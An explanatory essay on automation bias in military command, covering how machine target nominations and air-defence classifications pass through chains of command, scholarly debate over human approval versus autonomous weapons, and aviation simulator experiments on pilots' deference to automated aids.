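# Automation bias in military command: how training and the chain of command shape willingness to act on machine outputs

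## What automation bias is, and how a machine's output moves through a chain of command

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. It occurs in cockpits and cars as well as in war. In armed forces, the output may be a radar classification, a list of proposed targets or a warning of missile attack. The person relying on it holds one post in a chain of command, the line of authority along which orders go down and reports go up, and rarely acts alone. Whether anyone catches a mistake depends on what people at each post can see and what they are allowed to do about it.

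*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and AEGIS, its counterpart on US Navy ships. An operator or the software gives each object that the radar follows (a "track") an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. The identity is based on the track's location, speed and electronic emissions, and on whether it answers an Identification Friend or Foe query, a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply. In some modes the software then ranks the threatening tracks for a person to engage, and in others it fires unless a person halts it. The path below is an invented, simplified example for a missile battery that must ask a higher headquarters before it fires.

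| Step | What happens | Who can question it | What that person can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reading | The radar picks up an object and forms a track | Radar operator | Position, speed, height, gaps in the signal |
| Classification | Software labels the track hostile | Identification operator | The label and, on opening it, the data behind it |
| Recommendation | Software ranks the track as a threat to engage | Battery's fire-control officer | A ranked list and a countdown |
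| Report | The officer reports a hostile aircraft, inbound | Duty officer at headquarters | The report, and a shared map with the same label |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the engagement | The commander, and advisers if there is time | The report, the force's orders, news from other units |
| Order | The order to fire goes back down | Firing crew | The order, and a screen that still shows "hostile" |

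As a report moves along this path, the people who receive it have more authority but see less of the evidence. The operator who noticed a garbled transponder reply can't approve the shot, and the commander who can approve it receives the word "hostile" with no sign of doubt. Agreement can also mislead. The map at headquarters and the crew's screen both repeat the label that the software assigned at the start, so four people who agree may all be relying on the same piece of evidence. But headquarters sometimes knows things that the battery doesn't, such as the route of a returning friendly patrol, and passing this down in time can prevent a mistake that the operators could not have spotted.

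Attacks on ground targets usually take longer and involve more people. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets among the stages, which are spread over several levels of command. A target nomination is a proposal from a person or a machine to attack a particular person or place, and it comes near the beginning. Software can assist at every stage, so an officer who vets a nomination may be checking one program's output against another's.

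### Commission, omission and aversion

Researchers sort the errors of automation bias into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, as when the software labels an airliner hostile and the commander approves the shot. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. AEGIS crews, for instance, can switch on a setting that hides tracks that match preset criteria for clutter such as weather. If a real missile matched those criteria, the operator would not see it, and nobody higher in the chain of command would receive a report.

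An officer can wrongly approve a machine's output without automation bias, by checking carefully but misjudging ambiguous evidence. In automation bias, the machine's output replaces the checking, so a fair test needs a case in which checking would have worked. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment with West Point cadets that met this condition. It counted bias only where a subject could have verified the answer by eye but switched to the machine's wrong answer anyway.

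Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Calibrated reliance avoids both algorithm aversion and automation bias by following a machine as often as its accuracy in that situation justifies. A classifier that does well over open sea may do badly beside a civil air corridor, and an operator who trusts it equally in both places then trusts it too much or too little in at least one.

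Kahn and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that less automation bias does not necessarily mean more aversion. This follows from how they code answers. They count bias only when the machine is wrong and the person accepts its advice, and aversion only when the machine is right and the person rejects it. Someone who rejects everything scores zero on bias and the maximum on aversion, but someone who phones the air-traffic centre about each doubtful track and acts on the answer can score close to zero on both.

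There is a trade-off when the approver's evidence stays fixed, because a more sceptical officer will stop more good nominations as well as more bad ones. Extra evidence, or the time to read it, can reduce both kinds of error at once. Kahn and colleagues also hold that high bias necessarily brings low aversion. This seems too strong, although it is true of a person with blanket faith in machines. They note that AI errors at present often look plausible, so an officer who judges by plausibility could approve those errors while rejecting correct results that look odd.

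### From decision support to autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends an action, which a person then approves or rejects. Armed forces have had such tools for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer could redo the calculation by hand. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. An approver who wants to check a result may therefore have to find independent evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software improves the decision.

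An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the official American definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The definition, as it appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes operator-supervised weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and may override them. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only those targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

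A weapon's class depends on more than its equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to decide whether it engages or aborts. Patriot crews can change their system's class by switching its mode.

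For automation bias, the important difference between human approval and supervision is what happens when the person does nothing. Human approval, often called a "human in the loop", requires a person to accept a machine's recommendation before anyone uses force, so the attack does not go ahead if that person fails to respond. Under supervision alone, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, whether the supervisor agrees with it or is merely distracted.

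American policy leaves room for both arrangements. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. The Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it has not given a fixed meaning. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes future AI initiating actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

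These categories describe weapons and don't fit the software used earlier in the path well. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI that drafts courses of action for a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The definitions above come from the directive's 2023 text, and the White House ordered an update in June 2026.

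### Human agency, and reliance under orders

A person in the chain of command can still have little influence on the outcome. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. To have agency in these decisions, people need relevant information, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. They also need a sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of their act and its consequences. In the air-defence example, neither the firing crew nor the commander has all of these. The crew has a screen, but only seconds to look at it and a direct order to carry out. The commander can refuse but has only one word to go on. Either may feel that the decision was made elsewhere, the crew because it came from above and the commander because it came from the machine.

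Hesitation (a pause, doubt or refusal before acting on an order or a machine output) is an obvious but imperfect sign that someone is exercising judgment. People also hesitate over correct outputs, and a well-informed officer may approve a sound one without pausing.

Some reliance on machines comes from orders rather than bias. Kahn writes that F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle that gets the aircraft safely off the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely, so the Navy's flight manual directs pilots to stay off the controls while monitoring the launch closely. The pilots' reliance fits the computer's performance, but the Navy, rather than the individual pilot, calibrated it.

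Organisations can also build in automation bias. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues use the term for the doctrine and drill that favoured trusting the Patriot system, to which they partly attribute its friendly-fire incidents in 2003. The remedy depends on the source of the bias. If operators skip a check that their orders allow and that they have time for, training or a better display may help. If the orders leave no room for the check, retraining the operators will change little, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2026 paper, where they attribute over-reliance to human error unless standard procedures instruct operators to carry out the software's recommendations without critical thinking.

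Obedience and automation bias leave the same record, an approved nomination that was wrong. One way to distinguish them is to change the commander's order while keeping the machine's output the same. If the commander demands a check of every nomination, an officer who stops deferring to the machine was obeying, while one who keeps deferring despite having time to check is biased. A fast tempo complicates this test, because an approver with a hundred nominations to clear in a morning will tend to defer without being ordered to. Rules of engagement, a force's orders on when and against whom its members may use force and how much harm is acceptable, can have a similar effect when they set how certain an approver must be.

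### Counting deference and error separately

Suppose a decision-support system nominates 1,000 targets, and 90% of the nominations are right. The approver accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Then 20 of the 100 wrong nominations and 810 of the 900 right ones go forward, so 2.4% of the 830 approved targets are wrong.

If a new version of the software is right 99% of the time, only 10 nominations are wrong. If the approver grows complacent and accepts 60% of those, 6 go forward. In both cases in the table, the approver rejects 10% of the right nominations.

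| Per 1,000 nominations | 90% accurate system | 99% accurate system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 10 |
| Share of wrong ones accepted | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 6 |
| Right targets approved | 810 | 891 |
| Right targets rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| All errors | 110 | 105 |

Deference has tripled, yet wrong approvals have fallen by 70% and total errors have fallen slightly. In general, if a share *p* of *N* nominations is right and the approver accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones, then *N*(1 − *p*)*a* wrong targets go forward. Deference is *a* alone, so somebody who measured only deference would call the 99% system the more dangerous one. A count of wrong approvals alone would not show that the approver now stops two in five bad nominations, down from four in five.

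It is realistic to expect approvers to be laxer with better software, though how much laxer is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

With the 99% system, the approver blocks 4 wrong targets but also rejects 99 right ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Missing 99 right targets may be justified to save 4 lives if the nominations are people in their homes, but it is disastrous if they are incoming missiles. The last row adds the two kinds of error together, which treats them as equally serious, though they seldom are in war.

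Processing more nominations can also undo the gain. The 99% system lets through 6 wrong targets per 1,000, so a headquarters that used it to process 5,000 nominations in the time it once took to process 1,000 would approve 30 wrong targets instead of 20. Above about 3,300 nominations, it would approve more wrong targets than before. The increase would result from the institution's choice of tempo, without any individual approver becoming more biased.

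The sum leaves out omission errors, because a target or threat that the software never flags is not among the 1,000. It is also hard to measure *a* in the field. With only 10 wrong nominations, accepting 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. A force at war also often doesn't learn which of its nominations were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this by planting wrong outputs in tasks where they already know the answer.

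## Three views of what command and automation do to human judgment

Most people who study military decision-support systems agree that approvers let some wrong nominations through. They disagree about why, and about whether human approval does more good than harm. One camp thinks that obedience and automation reinforce each other until human approval is a formality. Another thinks that trained soldiers do question machines, and that the rules and tempo their superiors set are the greater danger. A third blames human fear, anger, fatigue and delay, and would move some decisions to machines. Several of the writers below agree with parts of more than one view.

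### Approval as a formality

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do.

Cummings's argument starts with distance. The military psychologist Dave Grossman describes resistance to killing as high in hand-to-hand fighting and low in long-range bombing. Stanley Milgram's volunteers in the 1960s were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when they couldn't see the victim. Weapons that operators control through a screen, sometimes from more than a thousand miles away, combine physical distance with what Grossman calls mechanical distance. Interface design can add to this distance. Cummings describes a military planning tool in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered help to people planning strikes.

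She then argues that people treat a computer as an agent when it acts by itself and shows them little of what it is doing. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software. Friedman and Millet found in 1997 that the 29 male computer science students they interviewed held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The sample is small, though computer science students might be expected to be less likely than most people to blame a computer.

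Someone who sees the computer as an agent can shift part of the responsibility onto it. Cummings's example is APACHE, hospital software that helps judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation. But if its recommendations keep proving accurate, she argues, overworked staff may come to treat them as the default, and a doctor can then feel that the computer decided to turn off life support.

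A soldier can say that he was following orders, but the commander who gave them has to take responsibility for them. Cummings warns that a decision-support system gives the commander a similar excuse, because he can claim to have followed the computer's recommendation. People also feel less responsible when they share a task with a group, and she suspects that the computer becomes another member of the group. The commander then defers to the computer and the crew defers to the commander, so a mistake by the computer can lead the crew to fire.

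Operators who feel little responsibility may still get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and wrongly shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage focused on human error.

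Elish's account of autopilot certification shows the mechanism most clearly. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Requiring a person to approve every strike could have the same effect, because each wrong strike would by definition be that person's mistake. Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was blamed after the machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She also doesn't oppose automation, and credits it with making air travel much safer.

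The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone together could explain why an empty procedure lasts. The approver feels too little responsibility beforehand to check carefully, and takes enough of the blame afterwards that the institution has little reason to change the procedure.

Several writers apply this reasoning to targeting. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. They want regulators to shift their focus from autonomous weapons to the software that advises people. Kahn and colleagues cite them and work by Ingvild Bode for the warning that operators could turn from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a program's output. Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, traces the problem in the post *Artificial intelligence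 in military decision making* (2024) to how newer, more complex systems work, which makes it harder for people to exercise judgment. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by the political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, argues that systematic killing by autonomous weapons would erode the moral agency of those who kill.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal and ethical scholars keep asserting, without evidence, that automation bias affects targeting. He says they overlook algorithm aversion, even though people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. In an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from software.

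One reply to the evidence of aversion is that researchers have repeatedly found automation bias elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a syndicated Financial Times column, mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers. Elish's cases suggest a better reply, which is that approval can be a formality even for someone who distrusts the machine. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it.

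### Trained soldiers and the orders above them

Soldiers learn automated tools under instruction, whereas drivers and office workers mostly pick them up as they go along. Kahn argues that this gives armed forces an unusual degree of control over the people who use the tools. They can test a system before anyone relies on it, write doctrine for it and drill operators in its use. They also have decades of experience with highly automated equipment under pressure. Kahn thinks they could overtake private companies in managing the risks of AI.

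Kahn, Michael Horowitz and their colleagues apply this reasoning to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. All cadets, whatever their subject, study military technology and the principles of decision-making and learn to work with AI tools. They will become Army officers when they graduate and can expect to use such systems where a mistake could kill people. So they have some of the knowledge needed to question a machine, and a strong motive to do it.

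The same paper sets out reasons to expect the opposite. The pace of battle may push officers to delegate to software they know makes errors. Officers who are very aware of their own limits may trust a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. And an average officer may not understand AI well enough to see where it fails. Kahn and colleagues tested both predictions and found the cadets better calibrated than comparable civilians, though they say they can't prove that training was the cause.

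If trained operators do use machines sensibly, many wrong strikes must originate higher up. Suppose a headquarters tells its officers to approve any nomination that the software rates at 80% confidence or more, and that these ratings are accurate. One in five of the nominations rated at exactly 80% will be wrong, and the officers who approve them will have followed their instructions. Kahn and colleagues attribute the results of Israel's use of Lavender, a program that lists suspected fighters, to the confidence levels that commanders accepted rather than to hurried operators.

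Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a fellow law scholar, go further and argue that an armed force could do much more harm with software even if nobody made a mistake. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, doesn't require a force to attack every lawful target, and in practice forces leave many alone. Some commanders hold back for moral reasons and others for pragmatic ones, such as making peace easier afterwards. Often a force lacks the capacity to find and attack them all. The harm armies do has therefore tended to stay well below the legal limit.

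Decision-support systems weaken the limit that human capacity places on how many targets a force can identify. Shereshevsky imagines people identifying 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. A force may not have the aircraft or munitions to attack that many, but suppose it attacks a tenth of them and each attack kills one civilian, a loss that commanders reasonably judge proportionate to the military advantage. About 1,800 civilians would die instead of 100. This could happen even if every nomination were correct and every approver careful, because the rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately and doesn't cap the total.

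Shereshevsky says that this view, the erosion of restraint, rests on theory rather than data. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that either rule might encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians.

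Shereshevsky also raises the most direct objection, that even without the software, a state in a bitter urban war might attack as widely as it could. It isn't known whether the state would destroy much less, and he leaves the question open, but his argument suggests a reply. Hatred between the parties can remove the moral and pragmatic reasons for restraint, and the state's capacity to attack may then be the only limit left. If so, software that increases that capacity would matter most in those wars.

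The argument from training fails if superiors set a tempo that leaves officers no time to check the machine's output. Kahn answers that armed forces can shape the conditions in which people and machines work together, even if they can't change human nature or build flawless software. This is true, but it assumes the people in charge want a slower, more careful process.

### Moving decisions to machines

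In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons could come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that they would then save civilian lives. He doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. He assumes that wars will continue and that armed forces will use such weapons.

He relies heavily on a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office for evidence of human conduct. From August to October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq answered it anonymously. It was the first survey in its series to ask about battlefield ethics.

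| Finding, as Arkin reports it | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

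Arkin also reports that 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and that about 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants. Angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels of anger, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations. He concludes from these findings and the history of wartime atrocities that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war in combat, even after training.

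The survey is weaker support for autonomous weapons than it looks. Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that mistreatment meant stealing from noncombatants, needlessly damaging their property, or hitting or kicking them. A weapon that selects its own targets wouldn't stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner, and the survey has no figure for unlawful killings. HuffPost reported that officials said they chose the units exposed to the most combat, so the percentages probably overstate the problem across the whole force.

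The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Arkin's. She told reporters that good leadership kept troops from acting on bad thoughts. That could explain why attitudes were worse than behaviour, but it doesn't fit the one in ten who reported actual mistreatment. The survey does support her on the importance of leadership, since it shows a failure of command that a better weapon wouldn't fix. A third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants.

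Arkin gives six reasons why machines might do better. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It needn't suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. It may have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from more sources before it fires. A robot attached to a unit could also report violations by everyone in it, which would help where soldiers won't report each other.

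He doesn't claim that such machines exist. He lists several unsolved problems, including turning the law into rules a machine can apply, telling fighters from civilians, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does.

The argument from speed is separate, and it assumes only that people are slow. A researcher's essay in The World (2013) claims that the tempo of battle often leaves people unable to make fully informed, rational decisions about lethal force. Missile defence is the clearest case. Eurasia Review's *Lethal Autonomous Systems And The Future Of Warfare* lists two American defences with some degree of autonomy: Phalanx, which protects warships, and C-RAM, which counters rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. If a ship's radar detects a missile 18 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 20 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds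 to read the screen and approve a response can deal with one such missile, but not with three at once.

In a simple model, whether approval is worth the delay depends on three quantities: the share of the software's "hostile" labels that are right (*q*), the share of mistaken engagements the officer would stop (*c*), and the extra chance that waiting lets a real missile through (*d*). If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile hit, approval is worth the delay only when (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than *qd*.

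In an invented example, software is right 95% of the time and an officer must approve each output before anyone acts on it. With several minutes available, the officer might stop half of the mistakes, with a 1% risk that waiting makes a correct response come too late. The check then stops a mistake in 2.5% of cases and delays a correct response too long in about 1%, so requiring approval is worthwhile. With 10 seconds, the officer might stop only a tenth of the mistakes and the risk from waiting rises to 20%, so the check helps in 0.5% of cases and does harm in 19%. In general, having less time makes the check both less effective and riskier.

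Cummings writes that Patriot operators in Iraq had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. She treats the accidents that followed as a failure of design and accountability. A defender of automatic fire could conclude that the Army should have stopped relying on the veto. That argument doesn't apply easily to most attacks on people or buildings, where nobody dies if the approver takes another hour.

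Critics of Arkin often doubt that machines can interpret a battlefield. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues this from his own mistake. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire after his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to approaching enemy fighters. The shots wounded two of his own men. Ramos accepts that AI might have flagged the contradictions that day, and that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude. But he thinks close combat among civilians requires reading intent and context in ways that AI can't. Arkin would agree about the machines of his own time but expect later ones to improve.

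Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raise a stronger objection to Arkin. They oppose autonomous weapons even if the machines obey the law better than people do, which is the hardest of Arkin's points to prove. A soldier can still decide to spare a lawful target, out of compassion or for no clear reason. They cite the cases of "naked soldiers" collected by the philosopher Michael Walzer, in which men chose not to shoot an enemy they could lawfully have shot. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would be required to kill where the law only permits it.

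Arkin can reply that his machines would hold their fire when in doubt, but this answers only part of the objection, because mercy matters most when the target is clearly lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that engineers might one day build in such restraint, but they see few signs that anyone plans to, and they worry that a machine made to imitate people could also imitate their revenge and hatred. They also concede that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice.

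### The questions on which they part

The disagreement turns on five questions.

1. Do trained people defer to machines? Cummings expects them to, especially under time pressure, while Kahn expects training to calibrate their reliance. Arkin's case can survive either result. If people defer, they add little to the machine, and if they override it when it is right, they add errors of their own.

2. Does training remove useful hesitation? Arkin counts soldiers' reluctance to fire among the difficulties of making effective fighters. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom not to fire as part of what keeps war within human limits. What matters is whether soldiers hesitate more over wrong targets than over right ones, and whether training reduces that difference.

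3. Does the chain of command catch errors? Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because shared responsibility weakens each person's share. More reviewers could still help if they bring new evidence. Accidents are hard to interpret here. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Cummings blamed a poor display and Arkin, in part, the crew's fixed expectations. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew rejected its answer.

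4. Would fewer humans mean fewer wrongful or catastrophic acts? Arkin is mainly concerned with violations of the law, and Shereshevsky with total destruction, including the lawful part. Autonomous weapons could reduce the first and increase the second. For nuclear weapons, a better average record might not be enough, since a single error could outweigh all the others.

5. Can armed forces make the human check work? That depends on what they want it to do. Shany and Shereshevsky think that even a tightly constrained choice may be enough to protect human dignity, because the approver can still refuse. Someone who wants to prevent wrong strikes needs much more than this, including time and independent evidence. Against incoming missiles, the most useful check may come hours earlier, when an officer decides where and when to switch on automatic fire.

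## Do pilots and laboratory subjects defer to machines?

Much of the early research on whether trained people defer to machines comes from aviation. Airline pilots have long worked with computers that give advice, and a flight simulator lets an experimenter plant a fault without putting anyone at risk.

### Faults planted in a simulator

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates flew simple simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers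 told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows the average results per student.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
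| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

This experiment is a fair test of automation bias, because a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each of the aid's mistakes. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, gaining about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and losing about 6 on the 12 where the aid failed. If a mistake on those 12 had counted twice as much as an ordinary one, they would have done better without the aid.

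The errors can't be explained by a belief that the aid was infallible, because the students thought it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, which fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been making excuses for their lapses.

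Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, whose instruments appear on computer screens. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco after the experimenters reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. When that system falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

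Some pilots remembered seeing several other indicators that confirmed the fire, though none had appeared, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, since people who know what to expect may see it when it isn't there. An officer who approved a wrong target could likewise sincerely report evidence that never existed, so investigators would need a recording of the screen as well as the officer's account.

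Shutting down an engine on a doubtful warning can be a sensible precaution if the aircraft has other engines. The pilots' answers count against that explanation. Still, one false alarm in a simulator can't show how often pilots make such mistakes in general.

### Attention, expertise and displays

People can follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the other evidence, look and discount it, or look without taking it in. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review of this research that attention is central to all three. Someone with several things to do will shift attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This is usually efficient, because the machine is usually right. Skitka's students had to keep working the joystick, and the aid gave them a reason to stop scanning the gauges.

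Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. Expertise helps a pilot interpret a gauge only if the pilot looks at it, and years with reliable equipment can teach a pilot that looking is rarely worth the effort.

Skitka gave Aviation Today several other explanations. One is that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, which is close to Cummings's point about groups. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who hasn't followed events closely may assume he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. A duty officer who takes over mid-engagement would be in a similar position.

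Mosier argues that cockpit displays can encourage this by inviting a quick, intuitive reading of information that needs analysis. Her example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The control unit showed the number they expected, "–33", but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which that number meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it flew into a mountain.

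### Accountability and training

If people check too little because they feel the machine is responsible, making them answer for the result might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful people both check more and feel more responsible.

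Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a clearer result in a separate experiment in 2000. Participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, which might be why a further reminder didn't change their behaviour, and the same could be true of officers. What officers answer for probably matters too, since an officer whose superior asks only how many targets the cell has processed has little extra reason to check any of them.

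Skitka's NASA report also compares three briefings, using 144 students and the same simulated flights. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31. A third group, also told to check but taught about automation bias and the errors it causes as well, still followed 2.59, or 43%. Only the lesson about automation bias made a statistically reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

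None of this reduced omission errors, probably because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no cue to check. A military procedure that requires an officer to verify every target nomination likewise gives the officer no cue to look for anything the machine missed.

Seeing a machine fail may teach people more than a warning does. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, instead of inferring checking from mistakes. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others, but still too little. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who checked least, but many others who checked too little never made that mistake.

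The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It also can't show whether the habit would last through months of work with a system that rarely failed. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, the habit would probably fade, and a force would have to keep planting failures in its exercises to maintain it.

### Two checkers and one display

Armed forces often respond to the risk of error by adding another reviewer. Suppose two people check a machine's output and each misses 30% of its errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3). But if both rely on the same display and are misled by the same things, they could both miss up to 30%, and at that limit the second person would catch none of the errors the first missed.

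In most real cases, two checkers' misses are partly correlated. If each checker misses a share *p* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 30% and *r* at 0.5, that share is 19.5%, compared with 9% if the misses were independent, so the correlation removes half the benefit of the second checker.

Skitka's experiment divided 144 students into 48 individuals and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to watch for events and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 events out of six, or 31%. Two independent observers who each missed 31% would together have missed about 10%, but Skitka found no significant difference between the pairs and the individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported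 in 2000 that the pairs were also just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions.

The pairs may have had a small advantage that the experiment failed to detect, but it would probably have detected a fall from 31% to 10%. Both students in a pair watched the same screen, and the one who was supposed to help also had arithmetic to do.

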